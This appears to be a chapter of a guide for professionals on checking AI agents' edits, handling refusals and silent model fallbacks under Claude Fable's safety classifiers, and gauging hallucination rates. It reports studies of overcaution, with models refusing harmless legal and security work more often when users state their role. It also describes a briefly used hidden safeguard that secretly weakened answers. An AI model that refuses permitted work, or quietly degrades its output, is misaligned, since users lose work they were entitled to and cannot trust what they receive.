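Before starting, the professional should save a copy of the original where the agent cannot write to it. They should also save each version the agent returns under its own name, so that they can go back to the last good one if a check fails. Repairing a damaged file is riskier because it may contain other errors that nobody has noticed.

Long tasks should be done in short runs, with a check after each. Splitting twenty edits into five runs of four reduces the damage only if somebody checks between runs and discards the bad versions. A single check at the end may find the damage, but by then all the later edits will have been made to a damaged document. Asking for one operation at a time also helps. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, the average score was 94.0 for tasks with one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6 for tasks that combined five.

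Each run should include only the files it needs, without old drafts or background reading. If the job concerns one chapter of a long report, the agent should get only that chapter. A person or a script should extract the chapter and put it back, because splitting and merging were among the operations the models handled worst.

When an exact rule describes an edit, using a script is safer than having the model rewrite the document. A model that rewrites a ledger generates every digit again and can get any of them wrong. A script that sorts the rows into files by category copies the amounts unchanged. The model can write the script, and the professional can review it and run it on a copy of the ledger. The script may still contain a mistake, such as skipping rows with no category, but the mistake will be consistent, and counting the rows will reveal it.

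Prose rarely follows an exact rule, so the alternative is to limit what an edit may change. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each edit. The contract specifies the version it applies to, the files the agent may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the passages that must remain word for word. For a change to a paper's title, the contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels. A separate program blocks any edit that breaks the contract.

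To test this, the researchers planted faults in the edits or in the files around them. In 180 runs each, two ordinary methods of patching a file let through 132 and 120 faults. Two versions of the contract system let none through and completed 84% and 89% of the tasks. Rewriting the whole file also let no faults through, but completed only about 4%. Git, the standard version-control program, merged the changes without conflict in 176 of 180 runs and still let through 123 faults, so a clean merge is poor evidence that a document is intact. Chen and colleagues used small, older models and documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A contract cannot check whether the new words are right. A lawyer can still apply the same idea by hand, telling the agent to change only clause 7, comparing the two versions, and rejecting the new one if any other clause differs.

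That comparison should come from a program that marks every difference, such as Word's Compare function. The agent's own summary of its changes can omit the change that matters. Asking a second model whether two versions match is also unreliable. When Laban and colleagues tried GPT 5.4 as a judge on versions of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the proper scores, and model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly. A text comparison can miss changes in spreadsheets, so the reviewer should also compare the formulas and the list of hidden sheets.

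### Reconciling a ledger

Version comparison works badly when an edit moves everything. If an agent splits a ledger into four files, a text comparison marks nearly every line as changed. Reconciliation solves this by comparing quantities that the edit should leave the same. Suppose a charity's ledger has 240 expense entries totalling £84,300, each already labelled with a category. Before the split, a spreadsheet formula or script counts and totals the entries in each category. Afterwards, it does the same for each new file:

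| Category | Entries before | Entries after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 48 | 48 | £52,800 | £52,800 |
| Rent and utilities | 36 | 36 | £14,400 | £14,130 |
| Programme supplies | 98 | 97 | £11,620 | £11,535 |
| Travel | 58 | 59 | £5,480 | £5,565 |
| All | 240 | 240 | £84,300 | £84,030 |

The overall count matches, so someone who checked only the number of entries would accept the files. The overall total is £270 short, and the category rows show that the shortfall is in rent and utilities. Since 270 is divisible by 9, a bookkeeper would first look for two swapped digits and would find a £630 electricity bill entered as £360. An £85 entry has also moved from supplies to travel, which changes the category rows but neither overall figure.

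These checks still miss a wrong date or payee, and two wrong amounts in the same category that cancel out. To find those, a script can combine the four files, match each entry to the original by its reference number and list every field that differs. This takes seconds, so there is little reason to rely on totals alone when the entries have reference numbers. In a double-entry ledger, where the debits and credits of each transaction sum to zero, the totals should cover only the expense accounts, because the grand total would still be zero if a whole transaction disappeared.

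If the model adds category labels that the original lacked, there are no original category totals to compare with. The overall count and total still show whether every entry survived, but a person who knows the accounts has to check the categories. In a patient's medication list, the number of drugs should match before and after an edit, but adding up the doses of different drugs is meaningless, so somebody has to compare each dose with the original.

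## Refusals and answers from a substituted model

A professional can compare a damaged file with the original, but a refused task leaves nothing to compare, and an answer from a weaker model looks much like one from a stronger model. The visible signs depend on which of these happened and on whether the request went through an app or an API (application programming interface), which a firm's own software uses to send requests to a model.

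| Event | What an app shows | What an API response or log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | A reply saying that it won't help | Ordinary text |
| A safety classifier blocks the request | A notice, and the conversation pauses | No answer, and a stop reason |
| Another model answers | A notice, and a label naming the model | A record of the fallback in the response or a separate log event |
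| The developer weakens the answer without notice | Nothing | Nothing |

The rows on blocks and substitutions cover Claude models and draw on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.

People easily recognise a refusal written by the model, but software may treat it as finished work because it arrives as ordinary text. Software can also miss a block, because Claude's API returns a stop reason in place of an answer, with status code 200, which normally means that the request succeeded. A script that looks only for error codes could file an empty summary for one contract in a batch of 500, turning the refusal into an omission error.

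After a substitution, Anthropic's apps stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. One flagged question in the morning can therefore leave the weaker model handling an afternoon of unrelated work. The label is also lost when someone pastes the answer into a memo. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so even professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what.

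The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results, connected services and the model's saved memory. A lawyer defending a client on a hacking charge might ask only for a timeline and still see a notice about cybersecurity, because attack code in the prosecution's forensic report triggered the cybersecurity classifier.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage screen for cybersecurity. A probe reads the numbers the model computes internally and flags exchanges related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the decision to block is based on its assessment combined with the probe's.

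### Claude Fable from June to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, but adds classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in the apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests.

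Outside testers triggered the safeguards more often than ordinary users did, because their tests contain more science. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, the rate was about 35%, and some switches happened mid-task. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

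Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the whole set in Fable's place. It did well enough on these exam questions that a user might never notice the difference.

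Substitution probably reduces performance more on long scientific tasks than on individual questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores for Fable 5.1 and for Opus 5, which now answers biology requests that the classifiers block. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and Opus 5 scored 56.6%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where an agent carries out research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The gap on particular biology tasks could be larger or smaller, since neither test consists only of work that the classifiers block.

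The rules changed several times over the summer. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A developer who had tested Fable 5 in June would have found it more restrictive in July, although its name had not changed.

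In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's restrictions on biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and had since retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with laboratory results, symptoms, coursework and more clinical tasks. It still handed queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so Anthropic described it as not yet usable for professional biology research.

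The September release, Fable 5.1, relaxed the cybersecurity rules. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards, partly because the model could now look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still did not handle penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, or looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed the 85% biology figure alongside the 60%, but the 85% was the improvement already made in August.

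By December, Fable 5.2 worked under much the same arrangement. Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology, chemistry and a narrow set of AI-development tasks, and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. No model answers a request that tries to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development.

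Choosing a cheaper Claude model doesn't always prevent a switch to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the newer Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for toxicology and virology requests. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology but has one for offensive cybersecurity.

### Why an average says little to a toxicologist

An overall fallback rate is an average weighted by what everybody asks:

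overall rate = sum over all fields of (share of sessions × fallback rate in that field)

Suppose that 96% of sessions are office work, 3.4% are everyday health and study questions, and 0.6% are professional toxicology and similar research. These shares are invented, but they match the figures Anthropic reported, with a fallback rate below 5% at launch and an 85% cut in biology fallbacks.

| Type of session | Share of sessions | Fallback rate at launch | After the biology update |
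|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Health and study questions | 3.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Toxicology and similar research | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| All sessions | 100% | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The overall rate falls by three quarters, but the toxicologist notices no change. *Claude Fable 5*, by the security firm CovertSwarm, made the same point about security work at launch. For security workers, it argued, "that 5% is the job", while a general office worker would hardly notice it.

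Longer sessions are also more likely to run into a block, because the classifiers check every request and the risk accumulates, as it does with editing errors. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a job of 60 requests would have a 45% chance of at least one block. Real blocks are not independent, because they cluster by subject, but a rate measured on short chats can still understate the risk for an agent that spends hours reading a case file.

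### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests to help develop other leading AI models, and this one did not notify users. According to the original wording, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the system could alter the user's prompt, add "steering vectors" that push the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of extra trained weights. The model would still reply, but less effectively. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

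Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. An engineer who receives deliberately weakened code may spend days looking for a mistake in her own work, and logs won't help her find the cause.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. Willison (2026) reproduces its statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one could be narrower and ship quickly with few false alarms. It called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

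Anthropic kept the restriction. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company defends it partly on national-security grounds, as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips. By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version probably catches more innocent requests than the hidden one did. The visible version is still better for professionals, because they can respond to a refusal but not to an answer that has been secretly made worse.

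### When the model itself declines

Most of the trouble with Fable came from the classifiers. Anthropic tested the models without the classifiers on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of the requests and Fable 5.1 declined none. In the Claude app, which adds its own safety instructions, the rates were 0.59% and 0.34%. The constant refusals some users met on biology in June therefore came mostly from the classifiers, and rewording a request more politely would not have addressed the cause.

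A test of requests to break rules produced very different figures. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) generated 1,290 cases in which a person asks for help getting round a rule. In most of them the rule was unjust, absurd, wrongly applied or imposed by a body with no right to impose it, or the person had a good reason to break it. Across 18 configurations of models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1, the models refused 75.4% of the requests where one of these conditions applied. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases but still declined to help.

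Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests, while Pattison and colleagues counted refusals to help with real rule-breaking, so the two results are compatible. Whether the second kind is over-refusal depends on how much one thinks a model should trust a stranger's account of an unfair landlord. Pattison and colleagues also left out requests to draft a complaint or challenge the rule legally, which are what a lawyer would usually make. Their study suggests that a lawyer advising on civil disobedience may meet refusals, but not that three quarters of legal requests are refused.

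Lawyers who handle confidential files often run small models on their own machines, with no outside filter, so any refusals come from the model's training. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, each with about eight billion parameters or fewer. They first used 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, on subjects such as violence and illegal acts. Some runs began by stating the user's role, as prompting guides often recommend. The role was either defence lawyer or legal counsel to a national supreme court.

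Three of the four models refused significantly more often when the user stated a legal role. For Gemma 4 and Apertus, stating a legal role raised refusals more than openly demanding that the model ignore its usual restrictions. Qwen 3 rarely refused, declining 21 of 1,000 prompts when the user stated no role.

The researchers then split the statements of facts from 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs each model refused, first with no role and then with the supreme-court role.

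| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.8 → 69.0 | 12.5 → 23.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
| Apertus | 1.4 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

The choice of model affected refusals far more than the role did. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 barely refused under any condition, while Llama 3.1 refused nearly a fifth of the English paragraphs even when nobody claimed to work for a court. Refusals also depended on language. Apertus refused almost one French paragraph in five, which a firm that tested it only in German would not have expected.

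Even a low refusal rate can leave many summaries incomplete. The judgments averaged about eight paragraphs of facts each. At Apertus' English refusal rate of 3.9%, 27% of the summaries would be missing at least one paragraph if refusals were independent (1 − 0.961⁸). In practice, refusals probably cluster in the most violent cases. Fewer summaries would then have gaps, but they would be for the cases where a missing paragraph matters most.

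These findings apply to small models and shouldn't be assumed to hold for large commercial ones. The researchers also found it hard to detect indirect refusals, in which a model writes something irrelevant instead of objecting. They suggest, but did not test, that harmless criminal-law text already resembles what safety training teaches a model to refuse, and that adding a claim of authority is enough to trigger a refusal.

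Something similar happens in cybersecurity. Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive refusal bias*, found that models refused defenders more often when the defenders explicitly said they were authorised, a result that Kucherenko and colleagues call the closest to their own. Anybody can type such a claim, so a model can reasonably give it little weight. But that would leave the refusal rate unchanged, and doesn't justify refusing people more often when they explain their work honestly.

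### The case for broad blocking, and the objection

Anthropic mainly argues that harmless and harmful requests in biology and cybersecurity often look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. People who want to do harm know this and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore adds a "safety margin" and deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless.

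The reasoning can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Blocking a request makes sense when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the chance that the request is malicious, H is the extra harm the answer would make possible, and B is the cost of turning away an honest user. If H is 10,000 times B, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. Close to that threshold, nearly everyone it turns away is honest. A large number of false alarms is therefore what one would expect from a developer that takes catastrophic risks seriously, and doesn't by itself show that the classifier is badly made.

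Anthropic also argues that in June it could either release the model with a broad filter or not release it publicly. Waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including the lawyers and accountants who never trigger it. The filter's wide margin also means that somebody who slips past its edge is likely to reach only low-risk material. Testers in an external bug bounty found no general method of defeating the launch safeguards in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

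Security professionals objected that the filter stopped work with no plausible connection to an attack. In a report by SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks "like reading a blog post". The security veteran Matt Suiche found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the filter. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the magazine CSO that Fable had rerouted his routine incident-response and forensic work to Opus 4.8, according to an article reposted on longform.social. These individual complaints from the first days after launch don't show how often such problems occurred, but they come from people with the expertise to recognise an attack.

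The professionals' case is strongest on H. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking the answer prevents little harm and still delays the defender. Anthropic's tests after the June suspension support this. The US government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained the new classifier to block the behaviour, even though this meant more false alarms in ordinary coding.

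Anthropic was under pressure to get its model back on the market, so the episode doesn't prove that it misjudged the danger in general. The later decision to allow vulnerability searches in source code is easier to justify. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the rule separates the two groups better than a ban on the whole subject. Broad blocking remains reasonable for work that could help produce a biological weapon, because the possible harm is enormous, but it is much harder to justify for reading a blog post.

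Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the scale works, a minor failure should be less likely to lead to suddenly tighter safeguards for everyone.

### What the professional can do

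The first step is to record which model answered. In an app, this means noting the model label before copying the text. A firm's own software should save the model's name and the stop reason with every response, and treat a response without an answer as unfinished work. These records are most useful when the whole firm keeps them the same way.

Users of Claude can also turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to send it to a weaker model. This suits a doctor working on a difficult case at her desk, but an agent running overnight may stop at ten in the evening and wait until morning. For an unattended job, it may be better to allow the fallback and check the log afterwards.

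When a substituted model has done some of the work, the reviewer should decide again how much to check, because errors are probably more likely. If the switch happened mid-task, the reviewer should start at that point and follow everything that depends on it. Suppose an agent screens 40 chemicals for a safety report and a weaker model takes over at the 25th. The last 16 entries need closer checking, and so does any conclusion that compares all 40. If the weaker model only reformatted a table, comparing it with the earlier version may be enough.

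Before adopting a tool, a firm should test it on real files from finished matters, using the instructions and languages its staff use. A criminal-law practice that tests with commercial leases will learn little about how often the tool refuses criminal work. The firm should count refusals, blocks and substitutions separately, because choosing a more suitable model may prevent refusals but not blocks or substitutions. If the tool refuses none of 60 independent files, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 5%, so a small trial can only rule out frequent refusals. The firm should repeat the trial after each update, because the classifiers can change while the product's name stays the same.

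Using real files raises a question of confidentiality. At launch, Anthropic kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test under that policy. Since September, eligible business customers have been able to use Fable with no data retention. A law firm should confirm that it qualifies before uploading a client's file, even for a test.

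People whose work regularly triggers the safeguards can apply for verified access, in which the developer checks who they are and what they do and then relaxes the relevant filter. In terms of the comparison above, the check lowers p, which a sentence typed into a prompt cannot do. Anthropic has two such programmes:

- The Cyber Verification Program covers defensive security work. It offers certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, including Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos-class models would join the programme in the near future.
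- The Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development. Its other safeguards stay in place. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it.

The second programme is meant for organisations that do research, so a pharmaceutical company's toxicology department is an obvious candidate, but a toxicologist who works alone as an expert witness may not be. She can select Opus 5 from the start, since it would have answered anyway. This also saves money, because Anthropic charges for a biology request that Fable blocks before answering and then charges separately for the Opus answer. She should judge the tool by how well Opus 5 does on her own cases, not by Fable's scores.

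Users can report a mistaken block through the app's feedback button, which may improve the classifier but won't resolve the block in time for a deadline that week. When no suitable model will do the work, the professional has to do it by hand or give it to a colleague, so it helps to find out early. A lawyer who tries a single medical report a month before a hearing can learn that her tool won't summarise the injuries in an assault case while she still has time to read the file herself, rather than finding out the day before.

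## How often models are confidently wrong, and what gives warning

A professional who sees a model refuse knows the work still needs doing, but a confident error looks like finished work, so the professional needs some other reason to doubt it. How developers train and score models gives some idea of where these errors will occur.

### Why models guess

The problem starts in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. Imagine mixing true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones and sorting them by the probability the model gives each. A model that wrote only true statements would have to give the false ones very low probabilities, so the sorting would go well. Conversely, if the sorting goes badly,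 the model must also write falsehoods:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − corrections

The corrections are small when a question has far more possible wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated.

Sorting is easy when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but hopeless for arbitrary facts that never appeared in the training text. A stranger's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They borrow the reasoning from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

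Like a birthday, a docket number, a tolerance from a single data sheet or a result from one small trial tends to appear in few places in the training data, so a reviewer should check such details first. Models also invent references to published work, even though a title usually appears in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

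Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the benchmarks developers compete on discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper gave no credit for that answer. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always gives a higher average score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

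Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A guess that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 90%, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and it should answer.

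A professional can also use the formula to work out the threshold from the harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 19/20, and an answer is worth using unchecked only if it is more than 95% likely to be right.

### Asking a model to abstain

Telling a model the threshold is of limited help. In the 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

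Small models' abstention depends on the prompt's wording and hardly on the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

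Abstaining that often also loses correct answers, since the same models got 35–61% of the questions right when Moon told them never to abstain. In another test, Moon gave the model the probability that an answer was correct, so it only had to compare that number with the threshold, but the threshold still made little difference. A firm that adds "say if you don't know" to its prompts may therefore get many more abstentions but not answers that meet its standard.

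If a model isn't given a confidence threshold for answering, it may use a low one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%, a level at which an answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

Models sometimes answer even when their internal calculations contain signs that they shouldn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the first word of each reply, the researchers compared the model's score for starting an answer with its score for starting a phrase such as "don't know". When they paired an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the model leaned more towards answering the answerable one 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the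 unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components. Those that promote answering act in the network's earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often. But it needs access to the model's internal numbers, which users of commercial models don't have.

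### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best-known comparison of current models is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The model has no search or other tools, and is told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

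The main score, now called the net score, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones equally:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate uses a different denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate. It failed to answer 40% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to half of those, or 20% of all questions. If it abstained on the other 20%, it answered 80% of the questions, and 20/80, or 25%, of its answers were wrong. In November 2025, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. These add up to 120%, so the hallucination rate can't be the share of all answers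 that are wrong.

At that time, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and 79% accuracy, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. It answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 minus 67). Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is roughly 57% (12 out of 21).

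Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they give wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. But they also give fewer right answers. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different settings, the lowest with a net score of 64. Both Gemini models rank below that, so neither can be right on more than about two thirds of the questions.

The better choice depends on how much harm an error would do. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted 3, Fable would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and a model with Gemini's hallucination rate would beat that with an accuracy of only 50%. A lawyer who wants leads to look up may therefore prefer Fable, while Gemini may suit someone who will act on the answer directly. But a low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model a good choice. LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest rate, at 8%, presumably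 because such a small model abstains a great deal.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. But newer models don't always guess less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 50%, 14 points higher than for Opus 4.8, although its net score improved. Both results come from the earlier version of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the December figures.

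Fable's scores also include answers from other models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions because of the safeguards.

A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra fell from 4.2% to 2% on launch day as the company edited its announcement. The same model could have rates of 2% and 51% because the rate depends on the difficulty of the questions and the denominator the tester uses. Neither figure predicts how many errors a brief or a treatment plan will contain. AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions and allows no search, so it probably overstates the rate of factual errors in work where the model has the right documents.

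### Errors when the facts are on the page

A model can have the facts and still reason about them incorrectly. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small simulated worlds where a program tracks what is true. In one, a character moves through rooms on a grid with doors, fires, floods and pressure plates, and the model answers questions about what it has observed. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about things directly in view, but on 25.3% of questions about causes and effects, such as what would happen after a certain action. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 3.7% and 20.1%.

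Extra reasoning did not reliably help. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about what was in view but more about cause and effect, where its error rate rose to 25.2%. Input format also mattered, as GPT-4o was wrong 6.8% of the time when it received a room as a list of objects and 13.6% when it received a map drawn in text characters.

These models date from May 2026 or earlier, and a grid of rooms is very different from a contract. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers should concentrate on what a model infers from a document more than on what it reports from it. A model given a contract will probably report the notice period correctly, but it is more likely to make a mistake working out what happens if one party gives notice late.

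### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get warning of an error is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. After the first stage of training, a model's probabilities are often well calibrated, because the training objective penalises any systematic gap between the probabilities and the actual frequencies. Later training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. Moon found that in small models, preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions by about 9 points.

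A model may also fail to act on the confidence it states. In Moon's tests, the models answered questions only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

A professional can measure calibration by recording the model's stated confidence before checking its answers. If 30 of 40 answers given with 90% confidence are right, "90%" means about 75% for that kind of question. The correction may not hold for other work. Moon used one set of trivia questions to adjust the models' probabilities and then applied the adjustment to another set. At a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than offering the models the option to abstain.

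A model's confidence in single claims is also a poor guide to the accuracy of a whole document, because small risks of error add up. Confidence fails as a warning mainly when the model has learned a mistake as fact, since it will state the mistake with high confidence. Checking the model's visible reasoning for signs of doubt is also becoming less reliable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

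### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Another way to expose a guess is to ask the same question several times in separate sessions. A model that lacks the knowledge often gives incompatible answers, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains, because no stable belief lies behind them. *Semantic entropy* turns the disagreement into a number. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "six years" and "6 yrs" count as the same, and calculates

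entropy = −sum over all groups of (share of answers × log₂ of that share)

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If six answers give a limitation period of six years, three give three years and one gives twelve, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers differ, it is 3.3 bits. The user then treats the answers as doubtful if their entropy is above a chosen level.

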